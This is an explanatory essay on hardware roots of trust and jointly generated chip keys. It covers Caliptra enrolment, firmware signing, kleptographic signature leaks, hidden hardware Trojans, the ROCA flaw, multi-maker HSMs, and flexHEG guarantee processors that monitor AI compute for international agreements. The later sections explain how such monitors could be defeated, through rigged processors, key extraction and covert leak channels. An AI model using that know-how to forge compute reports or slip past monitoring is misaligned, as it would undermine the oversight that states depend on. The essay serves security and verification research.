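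A reply on Intel's support forum, to a user who had asked whether Intel knew the root seal key, gives a different account. According to the reply, Intel burns random keys into its processors during manufacturing, then removes every trace of the root seal key from its systems. If the processor had made the key itself, Intel would presumably have had nothing to remove. Contributors to a trusted setup also promise to delete their secrets, but a sceptic can join the setup and add their own secret, whereas here Intel is the only contributor.

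Outsiders have little information to work from. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) relies on Intel's papers, manuals and a tutorial, with two patents filling the gaps.

Intel has a good reason to retain the provisioning secret. According to the Fedora Project, a certification enclave uses the fused secrets to derive a key that only the enclave and Intel have, and it needs this key to obtain a certificate. In the newer form of SGX attestation that *Blindfold* (2022) describes, another enclave creates the key that signs reports, and the certification enclave certifies that key. Intel certifies the certification keys of genuine processors, and the chain ends at Intel's root key.

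Intel keeps a copy of each processor's provisioning secret, so it can tell a real processor from an imitation, which wouldn't have the secret. But somebody who stole Intel's copies could presumably imitate the processors. A maker that kept no copies would need another way to recognise its own chips.

### Certifying a chip and not an imitation

The maker's certificate key resembles the DNSSEC root key in that it sits in an HSM and signs other public keys. Several governments could therefore each generate a share of it and require every share for a signature.

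With Caliptra, governments wouldn't need a joint key, because each could issue its own certificate for the same chip. The chip never checks the maker's certificate, which matters only to outside verifiers. CHIPS Alliance already allows a chip's owner to certify several of the chip's keys and leaves users to decide which certificate they trust. Each government's verifiers could require that government's certificate. If a government refused to certify new chips, its verifiers would reject them, but chips already in service would carry on as before.

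The extra certificates would take up little space. Caliptra uses a conventional signature of 96 bytes and a quantum-resistant one of 4,627 bytes, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. If three governments each provided both, the signatures would take up about 14 kilobytes per chip.

These measures protect the governments from forged certificates, but they don't ensure that a validly signed certificate belongs to a real chip. A public key looks the same whether its private key is in a processor or on a laptop. Suppose a factory submits a million public keys from real chips and one from a laptop, and every government honestly signs all of them. The laptop's owner can now sign any report and have it accepted as coming from a chip, even though nobody has stolen a key or violated the signing protocol.

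CHIPS Alliance acknowledges this enrolment problem. In Caliptra 1.0, an attacker between the chip and the maker's certificate authority could submit their own request and so impersonate a chip. In later versions, the factory's testing machine obtains a certificate request from the chip along with an HMAC, a code that the chip calculates from the request and a secret key. The HSM verifies the HMAC before it signs.

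That should stop a dishonest operator of the testing machine, but anyone who learns the secret key can still enrol an imitation. If the maker chooses the key, every government still relies on the maker to tell it which requests are real. Intel is in the same position as such a maker because of the secrets it stores.

CHIPS Alliance also advises makers to consider whether the equipment that writes the seeds could give several devices the same one. Two chips with the same device secret would have the same permanent public key, so governments that compared all the requests would notice the duplicate. But they wouldn't notice if the equipment had kept a copy of a seed, because software that later used the copy to imitate the chip would never need to enrol.

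The governments' representatives would therefore have to see each public key come out of a physical chip that had just received its secret. CHIPS Alliance expects millions of Caliptra devices. A factory running day and night to make a million a year would finish one every 32 seconds, whereas IANA sets aside an afternoon four times a year to use a single key. If one enrolment in a million were false, inspectors who watched 10,000 chosen at random would have a 1% chance of seeing it.

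### Two signatures on the firmware

Caliptra's firmware must carry two signatures, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. Two rival governments could each take one role, so that neither could load new firmware alone. More governments could take part by holding shares of one of the two signing keys.

The arrangement depends on how the factory sets the fuses. They always contain a hash of the vendor's public key. They can also contain a hash of the owner's public key, in which case the chip refuses firmware without that owner's signature. If the owner's hash is missing, the chip accepts any owner's key that comes with the firmware and records a hash of that key in its certificate. A remote verifier could then reject the chip's reports but couldn't stop the firmware from running.

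A shared firmware key needs every holder to sign, so each government has a veto. This veto does less immediate damage than one over the DNS root, where signatures expire within weeks, because the chips keep running the firmware they have. But if someone finds a flaw that lets a data centre's operator falsify reports, the government that controls the data centre has a reason not to sign the repair. Its rival could reject all reports from the old firmware, which would prevent deception but also suspend any agreement that depended on the reports.

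A stolen firmware key is less dangerous than a stolen attestation key for two reasons. The chip's certificates record a hash of the firmware, so verifiers who keep a list of approved versions can spot an unapproved one even if its signatures are valid. The key can also be replaced, within limits, because the reference design has fuses for 16 hashes of vendor keys and for revoking stolen keys.

The parties would also have to share control of the private keys that let engineers open a finished chip for debugging. Caliptra has room for eight such keys, with different privileges. Caliptra clears its own secrets when debugging begins and marks the debug state in its certificate. Even so, a government that had sole control of a debugging key could get access to a chip that its rival thought they controlled together.

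These protections work only if the chip checks both signatures and records the true hash. The code and circuit design that do this are public, and CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to adopt them unchanged. But its specification doesn't cover how a factory turns the design into silicon or tests the result. If a chipmaker altered the circuits to accept its own key, sharing the official keys wouldn't protect against that.

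### Mixing two governments' randomness into a chip

Measured against the conditions that protect a trusted setup, the device secret is the hardest of the three to share:

| Condition | Certificate key | Firmware key | Device secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the secret again | No, every new chip needs a signature | No, every new version needs a signature | No, the chip needs it whenever it powers on |
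| Contributors use their own equipment | Yes | Yes | Only to choose their random numbers |
| Anyone can check the result by mathematics | The signature, but not whether a chip holds the key | The signature | No |
| Anyone left out can tell | Yes | Yes | Not if the chip hashes the inputs together |

Suppose the factory supplies a random number *u*, and two governments, A and B, supply *a* and *b*. The chip calculates its device secret as

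d = KDF(u, a, b)

A KDF (key derivation function) is a kind of hash that turns its inputs into a key. If *a* is random and secret, B and the factory can't predict *d* even if they pool everything they know, so one honest contributor is enough, as with XOR.

Caliptra comes close to this. The 2.0 specification of July 2025 let makers take the seed from either the chip's own random number generator or an outside device such as an HSM. The 2.1 draft adds the option of combining the chip's random number with a value supplied during manufacturing. That value could come from one government or several.

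The other place is what CHIPS Alliance calls field entropy, random numbers that the owner adds after delivery. The 2.1 draft provides two slots of 16 bytes, so A and B could have one each. The provisioning guide instead lists four slots of 8 bytes, and the difference would matter if a government received only one 8-byte slot. Conspirators who knew everything else could guess that government's number and test each guess against the chip's public key. A 16-byte number has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, far too many to try, but a thousand machines that each tested a billion values a second would try all 2<sup>64</sup> values of an 8-byte number in about seven months.

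Field entropy protects against an attacker who copied the device secret before the chip reached its owner. The owner has the chip program the field entropy slots, registers the new local public key, and from then on accepts only that key, so the copied secret is no longer enough to imitate the chip. But if the chip chooses the numbers for the slots itself, the owner contributes only the command, so a government that wanted this protection would have to supply its own numbers.

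Registration raises the enrolment problem again. A thief with a copy of the secret can sign a certificate for a false local key, so CHIPS Alliance tells owners not to rely on the chip's permanent identity alone during registration. They need another way to know that they are dealing with the real chip. A would probably have to send its own people to connect to every chip before B installed it.

B would then physically possess the chip for years. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, which is sensible for a cloud company protecting its own machines. But a government that wants to read the fuses of a processor in its own data centre has plenty of time and may have a suitable laboratory.

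Like a jointly guarded HSM, the chip could ignore *a* and *b* and use a number its maker already knows. Neither government would notice, since neither can calculate *d* without the other inputs. They could check by revealing all three inputs and recalculating the public key, but then they would know the chip's secret and have to discard the chip.

Changing the formula would solve this part of the problem. Suppose the chip uses powers of 2 modulo 23, starts with the secret 3, and publishes 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 before it receives anything. A then gives it the number 5, which the chip must add to its secret to get a new secret, 8. The new public key is 2<sup>8</sup> = 256, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. A can check this key by multiplying the first public key by 2<sup>5</sup>, since 8 × 32 is also 256 and leaves the same remainder. If the chip had ignored the 5, the two results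 wouldn't match. B can then add its own number and make the same check.

This gives each government the same assurance a trusted-setup contributor has, that its randomness went into the result. Caliptra's keys come from hashes and would need a different derivation, and its quantum-resistant keys can't be added together this simply. Even with this formula, the chip ends up holding the whole secret and could pass it on.

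### A signature that carries its own key

Young and Yung (1996), in *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography*, examined devices whose users can't see inside them. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Dark Side of Cryptography* describes a crude attack in which the manufacturer fixes the starting value of the random number generator, so a reverse engineer who finds that value can also calculate the private keys. It contrasts this with the kind of attack Young and Yung introduced, which lets only the manufacturer calculate the keys.

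The Schnorr signature from the earlier examples shows how. Suppose the chip's private key is 4, and the manufacturer has hidden its own public key, 8, in the chip and kept the matching private key, 3, to itself.

- For one report, the chip picks the random number 4, so the signature contains 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.
- For the next report, it should pick a new random number. Instead it raises the hidden 8 to the power 4, which leaves 2, and uses that.
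- The manufacturer sees the 16 in the first signature and raises it to the power 3, which also leaves 2. It now knows the random number in the second signature.
- If the second report's challenge is 3, the second part of its signature is 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, or 3 modulo 11. The manufacturer solves 3 = 2 + 3*d* and finds that *d* is 4.

The manufacturer has recovered the private key from two published signatures. Both signatures are valid, and in a group of realistic size the random number in the second would look like any other. Someone who took the chip apart and found the 8 would know something was wrong, but couldn't recover the key without the 3.

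Simmons's hidden channel could carry long messages only if the receiver already knew the signing key. Here the channel delivers the signing key itself. The chip leaks the finished secret rather than the random numbers that went into it, so the channel works however well A and B chose those numbers.

A specification can require the chip to calculate each signature's random number from the message and the private key, so that the number is fixed by those inputs. But only someone with the private key can confirm that the chip did this. Desmedt's protocol, in which the host helps choose the number, would close this channel but require an exchange of messages for every signature. The chip could still leak its secret through timing.

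### Weak generators that passed their tests

A maker that wanted to know a chip's secrets could also weaken its random number generator. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) extended earlier work on a way to do this without adding circuits. Transistors depend on impurities, called dopants, that the manufacturer adds to small regions of silicon. Changing the dopant in a transistor can leave part of the circuit permanently on or off. The wiring looks the same, so the change escapes most detection techniques, including close optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good.

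Becker (2013) applied this to the random number design in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator passes its raw randomness through a cipher, which makes the output look random even if very little of the input varies. By holding most of the input constant, the saboteur can choose how many bits remain unpredictable. With 32 unpredictable bits instead of 128, the output still passed NIST's statistical tests. But 32 bits allow only about 4.3 billion possible outputs, which a computer could try in 72 minutes at a million a second.

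The sabotaged design also passed its built-in self-test, the only functional test available. The designers had ruled out others for security reasons, presumably because any connection that lets a tester read the generator's internal state could also let a thief read it. Schneier, in *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips*, added that a saboteur could make the change very late in the design process, when the factory prepares its masks, so reviewing the published design files would not reveal it.

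This was a demonstration on a design, and nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice when the work came out. It shows that passing the tests is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that any maker has cheated.

Government contributions would help against this kind of sabotage if it affected only the generator. Even if the factory's *u* had just 32 unpredictable bits, an honest 128-bit *a* would keep *d* secret. But a saboteur who can fix the registers inside the generator can presumably also fix the ones that hold *a* and *b*.

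An honest mistake can have a similar effect. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reported a flaw in how a widely used software library chose prime numbers for RSA keys. The library ran on smartcards, security tokens and other secure chips made by Infineon, according to *ROCA* (2017), the disclosure by the research group CRoCS. The primes followed a pattern that made them much easier to guess. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most 100 years on one processor core, or about five weeks on a thousand cores, and half as long on average.

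The researchers estimated that ROCA affected at least tens of millions of devices. SC Magazine's *ROCA vulnerability threatens RSA encrypted devices on heels of KRACK scare* (2017) noted that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under two security schemes. One was FIPS 140-2, the American standard that IANA has relied on for its HSMs.

The fault was in the step that turns random numbers into a key. Good randomness didn't help, because the library discarded much of it. If a chip derived its signing key from *d* by a faulty method, it could waste the contributions from A and B in the same way.

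Outsiders were able to find the Infineon flaw because the affected public keys share a fingerprint that an ordinary laptop can detect in microseconds. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental flaws but less so about sabotage, since a competent saboteur would avoid leaving a pattern that outsiders could recognise.

### A million secrets that nobody can change

Estonia's identity cards used the faulty Infineon chips. The authorities blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates through a nationwide programme, as anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) recounts. At the time, officials had seen no evidence of identity theft. IANA also has a procedure for replacing the DNS root key, which it first followed in 2018.

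Nobody can replace a fused secret in this way. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, the manual for another open-source root of trust, warns that writing to the same fuses twice may damage the memory. In Caliptra, once the factory locks the fuses that hold the seed, nobody can change them except to erase them when the chip goes out of service. The certificate for the permanent identity expires on 31 December 9999.

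Field entropy lets the owner renew the local identity, but only until the empty slots run out, which may happen before a later buyer gets the chip. It also doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example while the chip is away for repair. Replacing the certificate key would be easier, because governments that had kept a list of the public keys they certified could certify them again with a new key without opening any machines.

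Permanence is a greater problem when there are many chips. To help create a million device secrets, a government would have to generate a million random numbers, get each into the right chip without anyone seeing it, and delete its copies. It could instead calculate the numbers from a single master secret and each chip's serial number, but a thief who obtained the master secret before the government deleted it would know all of the government's contributions.

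A few failures among so many chips are likely. If each chip has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking its secret, the chance that at least one chip in a batch of a million will leak is 63%. Researchers have already recovered root attestation secrets from deployed processors, as Shen and Qin did with an AMD server chip.

One leaked device secret does less harm than a leaked certificate key because it lets someone impersonate only one chip. A verifier that tracked how much work each chip reported might notice if one claimed to do the work of thousands. The verifier could also remove that chip from its list. But if the fault were in the design, as it was at Infineon, it would affect every chip of that type, and the governments would have to choose between replacing the hardware and continuing to rely on reports that either of them might be able to forge.

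## Can inspection or combining chips from rival makers restore the guarantee?

Combining chips from rival makers restores the guarantee for keys and signed statements, but not for confidential data. If each maker supplies a chip and a signature requires all of them, one honest maker is enough to prevent a forgery. But a chip that processes unencrypted data can leak it by itself. Inspection can catch sabotage that affects many chips but will probably miss it if only a few are affected. The AI-governance proposals of 2025 rely on both methods but include little detail on how the chips' keys should be generated.

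### An HSM built from rivals' smartcards

A DNSSEC HSM holds the complete root key, so users must trust its maker. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, an HSM that spreads each key over several chips from different makers. The key stays safe as long as at least one of those chips is uncompromised, even if nobody can tell which one.

The prototype is a circuit board with 120 smartcards, in 40 groups of three from different manufacturers. All three cards in a group must take part in each of its signatures. This makes key generation simpler than in the 2-of-3 example, because each card's own secret serves as its share. Each card picks a secret and calculates a public value from it. The cards exchange hashes of these values before revealing them, so that no card can choose its value to control the joint key. They then multiply the values to get the joint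 public key. The private key is the sum of the three secrets, which no card ever calculates.

Before signing, an ordinary computer called the host collects random values from the cards, one set for each numbered future signature. To sign a message, it sends the cards the next number and a hash of the message. Each card rejects a number it has already used, because repeating a random value would reveal the card's share. If the number is new, the card returns its part of a Schnorr signature, and the host adds the parts together.

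The cards don't have to communicate with one another to sign, so a signature took about half a second however many cards were in the group. With all 40 groups working at once, the board performed 77 signatures or 315 decryptions a second. Creating a key took 0.3 seconds longer with three cards than with one. A single group could therefore hold the maker's certificate key and easily sign fast enough for a factory that makes a million chips a year.

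The protection depends on the makers being independent. If each of three makers has a 10% chance of supplying a rigged card, the chance that all three cards are rigged is one in a thousand. But if one company designed all the cards, Myst protects only against sabotage in the factories. Mavroudis and colleagues also assume that both the programmers and the operator who chooses and sets up the cards are honest. Rival governments could rely less on that assumption if each supplied and programmed its own card. Each card would also need its own rules about what to sign, because otherwise a host with permission to use the cards could get any statement signed without learning the key.

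Myst's security proof covers only a fixed number of signing requests, and its guarantee weakens with each request. Myst also lacks FROST's second random number and lets the host collect thousands of values in advance, so anyone building such a device today should probably use FROST's method.

Myst offers no protection against a maker that wants to stop it. Every group has the same mix of makers, so a hidden off switch in one maker's chips could disable all 40 groups. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this because a card that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that quietly leaks secrets.

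### Two signatures on one report

Smartcards can protect a certificate key but can't monitor an AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small chip that monitors the AI chip and signs claims about its work. The proposal, known as flexHEG, would let a state show that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure.

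Rival blocs might not trust the same guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two, one from each bloc, and passing everything through both. If the processors' outputs differ, the device could lock down. Doubling the hardware might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%, which they think would be tolerable.

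For attestation, the verifier can require signatures from both makers' processors. Suppose country B's data centre claims to have run an approved test program but ran something else. B's chipmaker may have built its processor to sign the false report anyway. But country A's processor has measured the program that actually ran and doesn't sign, so the verifier rejects the report. Forging a report would require both makers to cooperate, so other countries can rely on the reports if they believe the two blocs won't collude.

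The lock-down design needs a mechanism that both blocs trust to compare outputs. Requiring two signatures avoids that need, because each government can check the signatures on its own computer.

Either maker can still halt the system. If the processors only report, a missing signature leaves the data centre running, although the other side may suspect cheating. If the processors can also lock the device, a hidden switch in A's processor could shut down B's data centres in a crisis. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) acknowledges the risk that one compromised processor could be used for sabotage, and mentions using three processors and a vote. If two out of three were enough, one maker couldn't halt the system, but any two makers together could forge a report, which is the same trade-off as with a shared signing key.

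Two signatures also offer less protection if the cheat has physical possession of the chips. B has both processors in its own building, so if B's chipmaker cooperates, B needs only to extract the key from A's processor or feed that processor false measurements. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures from different blocs, so that B would have to get through at least one it hadn't designed.

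### A leak needs only one chip

Adding a second guarantee processor makes reports harder to forge, because every chip that has to sign a report must be rigged. It also makes leaks more likely if it can read the data, because one rigged chip is enough to leak it. Suppose an accelerator and two guarantee processors all see a model's unencrypted data, and each independently has a 5% chance of being rigged. The chance that both processors are rigged, and so could forge a report, is 0.25%, compared with 5% for a single processor. The chance that at least one of the three chips could leak the data is about 14%, compared with just under 10% if there were only one processor.

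Mavroudis and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier designs that ran one computation on several chips. Myst avoids the problem because each card sees only a share of the key. Chips can also split data into shares, but it is hard to compute with them. Suppose one chip holds 4 and 2 and the other holds 3 and 6, so the hidden numbers are 7 and 8. To add these numbers, each chip adds its own pieces, giving 6 and 9, and the total is 15. To multiply them, the chips need

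4 × 2 + 4 × 6 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 56

The two middle products combine pieces from different chips. The chips can calculate them without revealing the pieces, but they have to exchange messages to do it. AI models consist largely of multiplications, so these exchanges would make a large model far slower.

A more practical approach is to control what leaves the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe an interlock, a component on the only data path in or out of the enclosure, which can encrypt everything passing through. They estimate that encrypting the traffic on an Nvidia H100's fast links to other accelerators would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power.

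Two interlocks in a row, from rival makers A and B, could restore some of the guarantee. If A's interlock encrypts the data and B's encrypts the result, B's never receives the unencrypted data. A's does, but B's encrypts anything that A's hides in its output. Neither maker could then read the traffic without the other, as long as the receiving end were equally secure.

This works only if data can't escape another way. Mavroudis and colleagues list radio, sound and light among the channels a rigged chip might use, and a chip could also signal by delaying its messages. A government that ran the data centre could check everything its rival's processor sent before releasing it, as the host could in Simmons's monitoring stations. But it couldn't do much about an accelerator that hid information in results the government had agreed to share.

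### How many chips must inspectors open?

Inspectors can also look for sabotage directly, by imaging a chip and comparing it with the approved design. The most detailed methods destroy the chip because inspectors have to strip away its layers, so they can examine only a sample. If a share *p* of the chips is altered and inspectors choose *n* at random from a large batch, the chance that the sample includes an altered chip is

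1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Altered chips | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

If a batch of a million chips contains ten altered ones, inspectors would have to destroy about 259,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in a thousand. This would have a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there were ten and 0.1% if there were one. They think a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model. Training a forbidden model would take many, so sampling protects limits on training much better than it protects secrets.

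They also propose giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that a saboteur can't arrange to buy the whole altered batch. But a saboteur may not need all of it. If ten devices in a million are altered, a government that buys a tenth of the million has a 65% chance of receiving at least one altered device.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If they recognise only half, the 95% in the table's first row falls to 78%. If the saboteur changed only the dopants in a few transistors, which most detection techniques miss, opening more chips might not help. But a saboteur who changes the design alters every chip, so inspectors who know what to look for need to open only one.

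The rivals could choose which chips to inspect by a joint coin toss with sealed commitments. One honest participant would then be enough to make the choice unpredictable, if the maker had already handed over the batch and couldn't swap any chips. The guarantee works well here because nobody has to keep the result secret or use it again.

### Cameras and open designs

Inspectors wouldn't have to rely on samples if they could examine a chip without damaging it. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) shows how to photograph the inside of a chip from the back with a slightly modified digital camera, because silicon is transparent to infrared light. The chip can stay in the finished product, so in principle a government could check every chip it receives, though it would probably have to remove the cooling equipment from an AI accelerator first.

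The images have limited resolution because the light has a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres, whereas the smallest parts of a modern transistor measure tens of nanometres or less. They can reveal a large extra circuit or a missing block, but not a change to a single transistor. Huang proposes combining them with self-tests to cover the finer details. This would make sabotage harder, but the weakened random number generator that Becker and colleagues designed would probably have passed both checks.

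An image of a chip is useful only if inspectors know what the chip should look like. The designs of OpenTitan and Caliptra are public, so any government can study them. But matching a scanned chip to its published design is still a research problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that open processors are far less powerful than the best AI hardware. The open processors could serve as guarantee processors, but the accelerators that handle the secret data would remain closed.

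Open designs can also contain deliberate weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards with public specifications. They suggest that rivals develop the most sensitive components together and justify each design choice to one another. This would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce, though it would take longer than adopting an existing design.

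Petrie and Aarne offer another option, a programmable chip called an FPGA. Its regular structure may be easier to inspect, and its users choose its circuit after the chip is made. They can pick from many equivalent layouts, so a saboteur in the factory wouldn't know which part of the chip to attack.

### Observers in the factory

Observers can also watch production. Aarne and Petrie propose having a representative of each major bloc on site, along with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Some machines might need an international official's approval before they could make a different design. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the guarantee processors, and each production line's output would go to randomly chosen test sites. They argue that a saboteur would have to defeat several of these measures at once, so compromising even a few chips would be extremely difficult.

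Apple already uses an outside observer when it inspects its own servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that runs AI requests from the company's devices in data centres. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and turns on a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again while a third party not affiliated with Apple monitors the process. The server receives a certificate for its keys only after this check.

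This order helps with the enrolment problem, in which an honest authority certifies a key that belongs to a laptop rather than a chip. The certificate follows a check of a particular machine, so an impostor would have to get a physical server past the inspectors or interfere with the last step. But the keys derive from a secret in Apple's own chip, and an observer watching the assembly can't tell whether a copy of that secret exists. Apple also chose the observer, whom the post doesn't name.

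Apple has also published an audit report on its provisioning controls for the year to 30 April 2026, which includes management's own statement that the controls were effective (Apple, 2026). The report is useful evidence for customers who already trust Apple, much as IANA's annual audit is for users of the DNS.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google Cloud, in collaboration with Google and Nvidia. Apple had never used other companies' data centres for the service before, so its position is now a little closer to that of a government relying on a rival's building. However, the three companies are partners with contracts and reputations to protect, and none of them is targeting Apple's customers.

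### Where the proposals get their keys

Most of the AI-governance proposals assume that a chip already has a secure key. In their overview of flexHEG, Petrie and colleagues describe a device that signs claims with a private key and erases the key if anyone tampers with the enclosure. They would let different parties control the device's rules, from its owner to a group of states. They also want every party to be satisfied with how the supply chain is monitored, which would presumably have to include monitoring how the key is created. Aarne and Petrie discuss overseeing production in more detail, but their list of measures has no step for creating the key.

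*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists security features in chips as one of six ways to verify an agreement, but says untrusted suppliers are a severe problem for them. Its selected research challenges include open designs for secure hardware and small computing clusters that both sides can guard, but not a protocol for creating keys jointly. Some of the checks in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rely on a data centre that both sides trust. The paper says it is unclear what would give them that trust, and that the work might take years.

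Petrie and Aarne come closest to specifying a key procedure, though mainly for keys other than the device's own. For firmware updates, they provide a short program that accepts an update once it counts enough valid signatures from different authorised parties. Each party uses its own ordinary key, so nobody has to generate a joint one. An update can also change the list of parties or the number of signatures required. They point out that a signature proves a party approved an update, but proving that a party didn't approve one would probably take evidence from every device that holds that party's key.

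Petrie and Aarne also explain how guarantee processors would set up encrypted links. Each processor generates a random session key and encrypts it with the public keys of the processors allowed to receive its data. Each processor therefore needs its own key pair, and the others must know which public key is genuine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring production publish its own table of public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. If a maker tried to list a chip that doesn't exist, honest monitors' tables wouldn't include it. But the tables can't show whether somebody has a copy of a real chip's private key.

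The device could get its own key from a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny variations in the hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall, so that cutting the wall would also destroy the key. Nobody has to choose or deliver such a key, which removes the risk that the factory keeps a copy of a key it supplied. However, the governments contribute no randomness, and the circuit that measures the mesh has access to the whole key.

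Their plan for developing flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million and has four projects: the enclosure, the guarantee processor, a way to record what the AI chips compute, and software to check those records. They allow 10 to 40 person-years for designing the processor, which must include a secure random number generator. None of the four projects covers who supplies a device's first secret or who watches when the device receives it.
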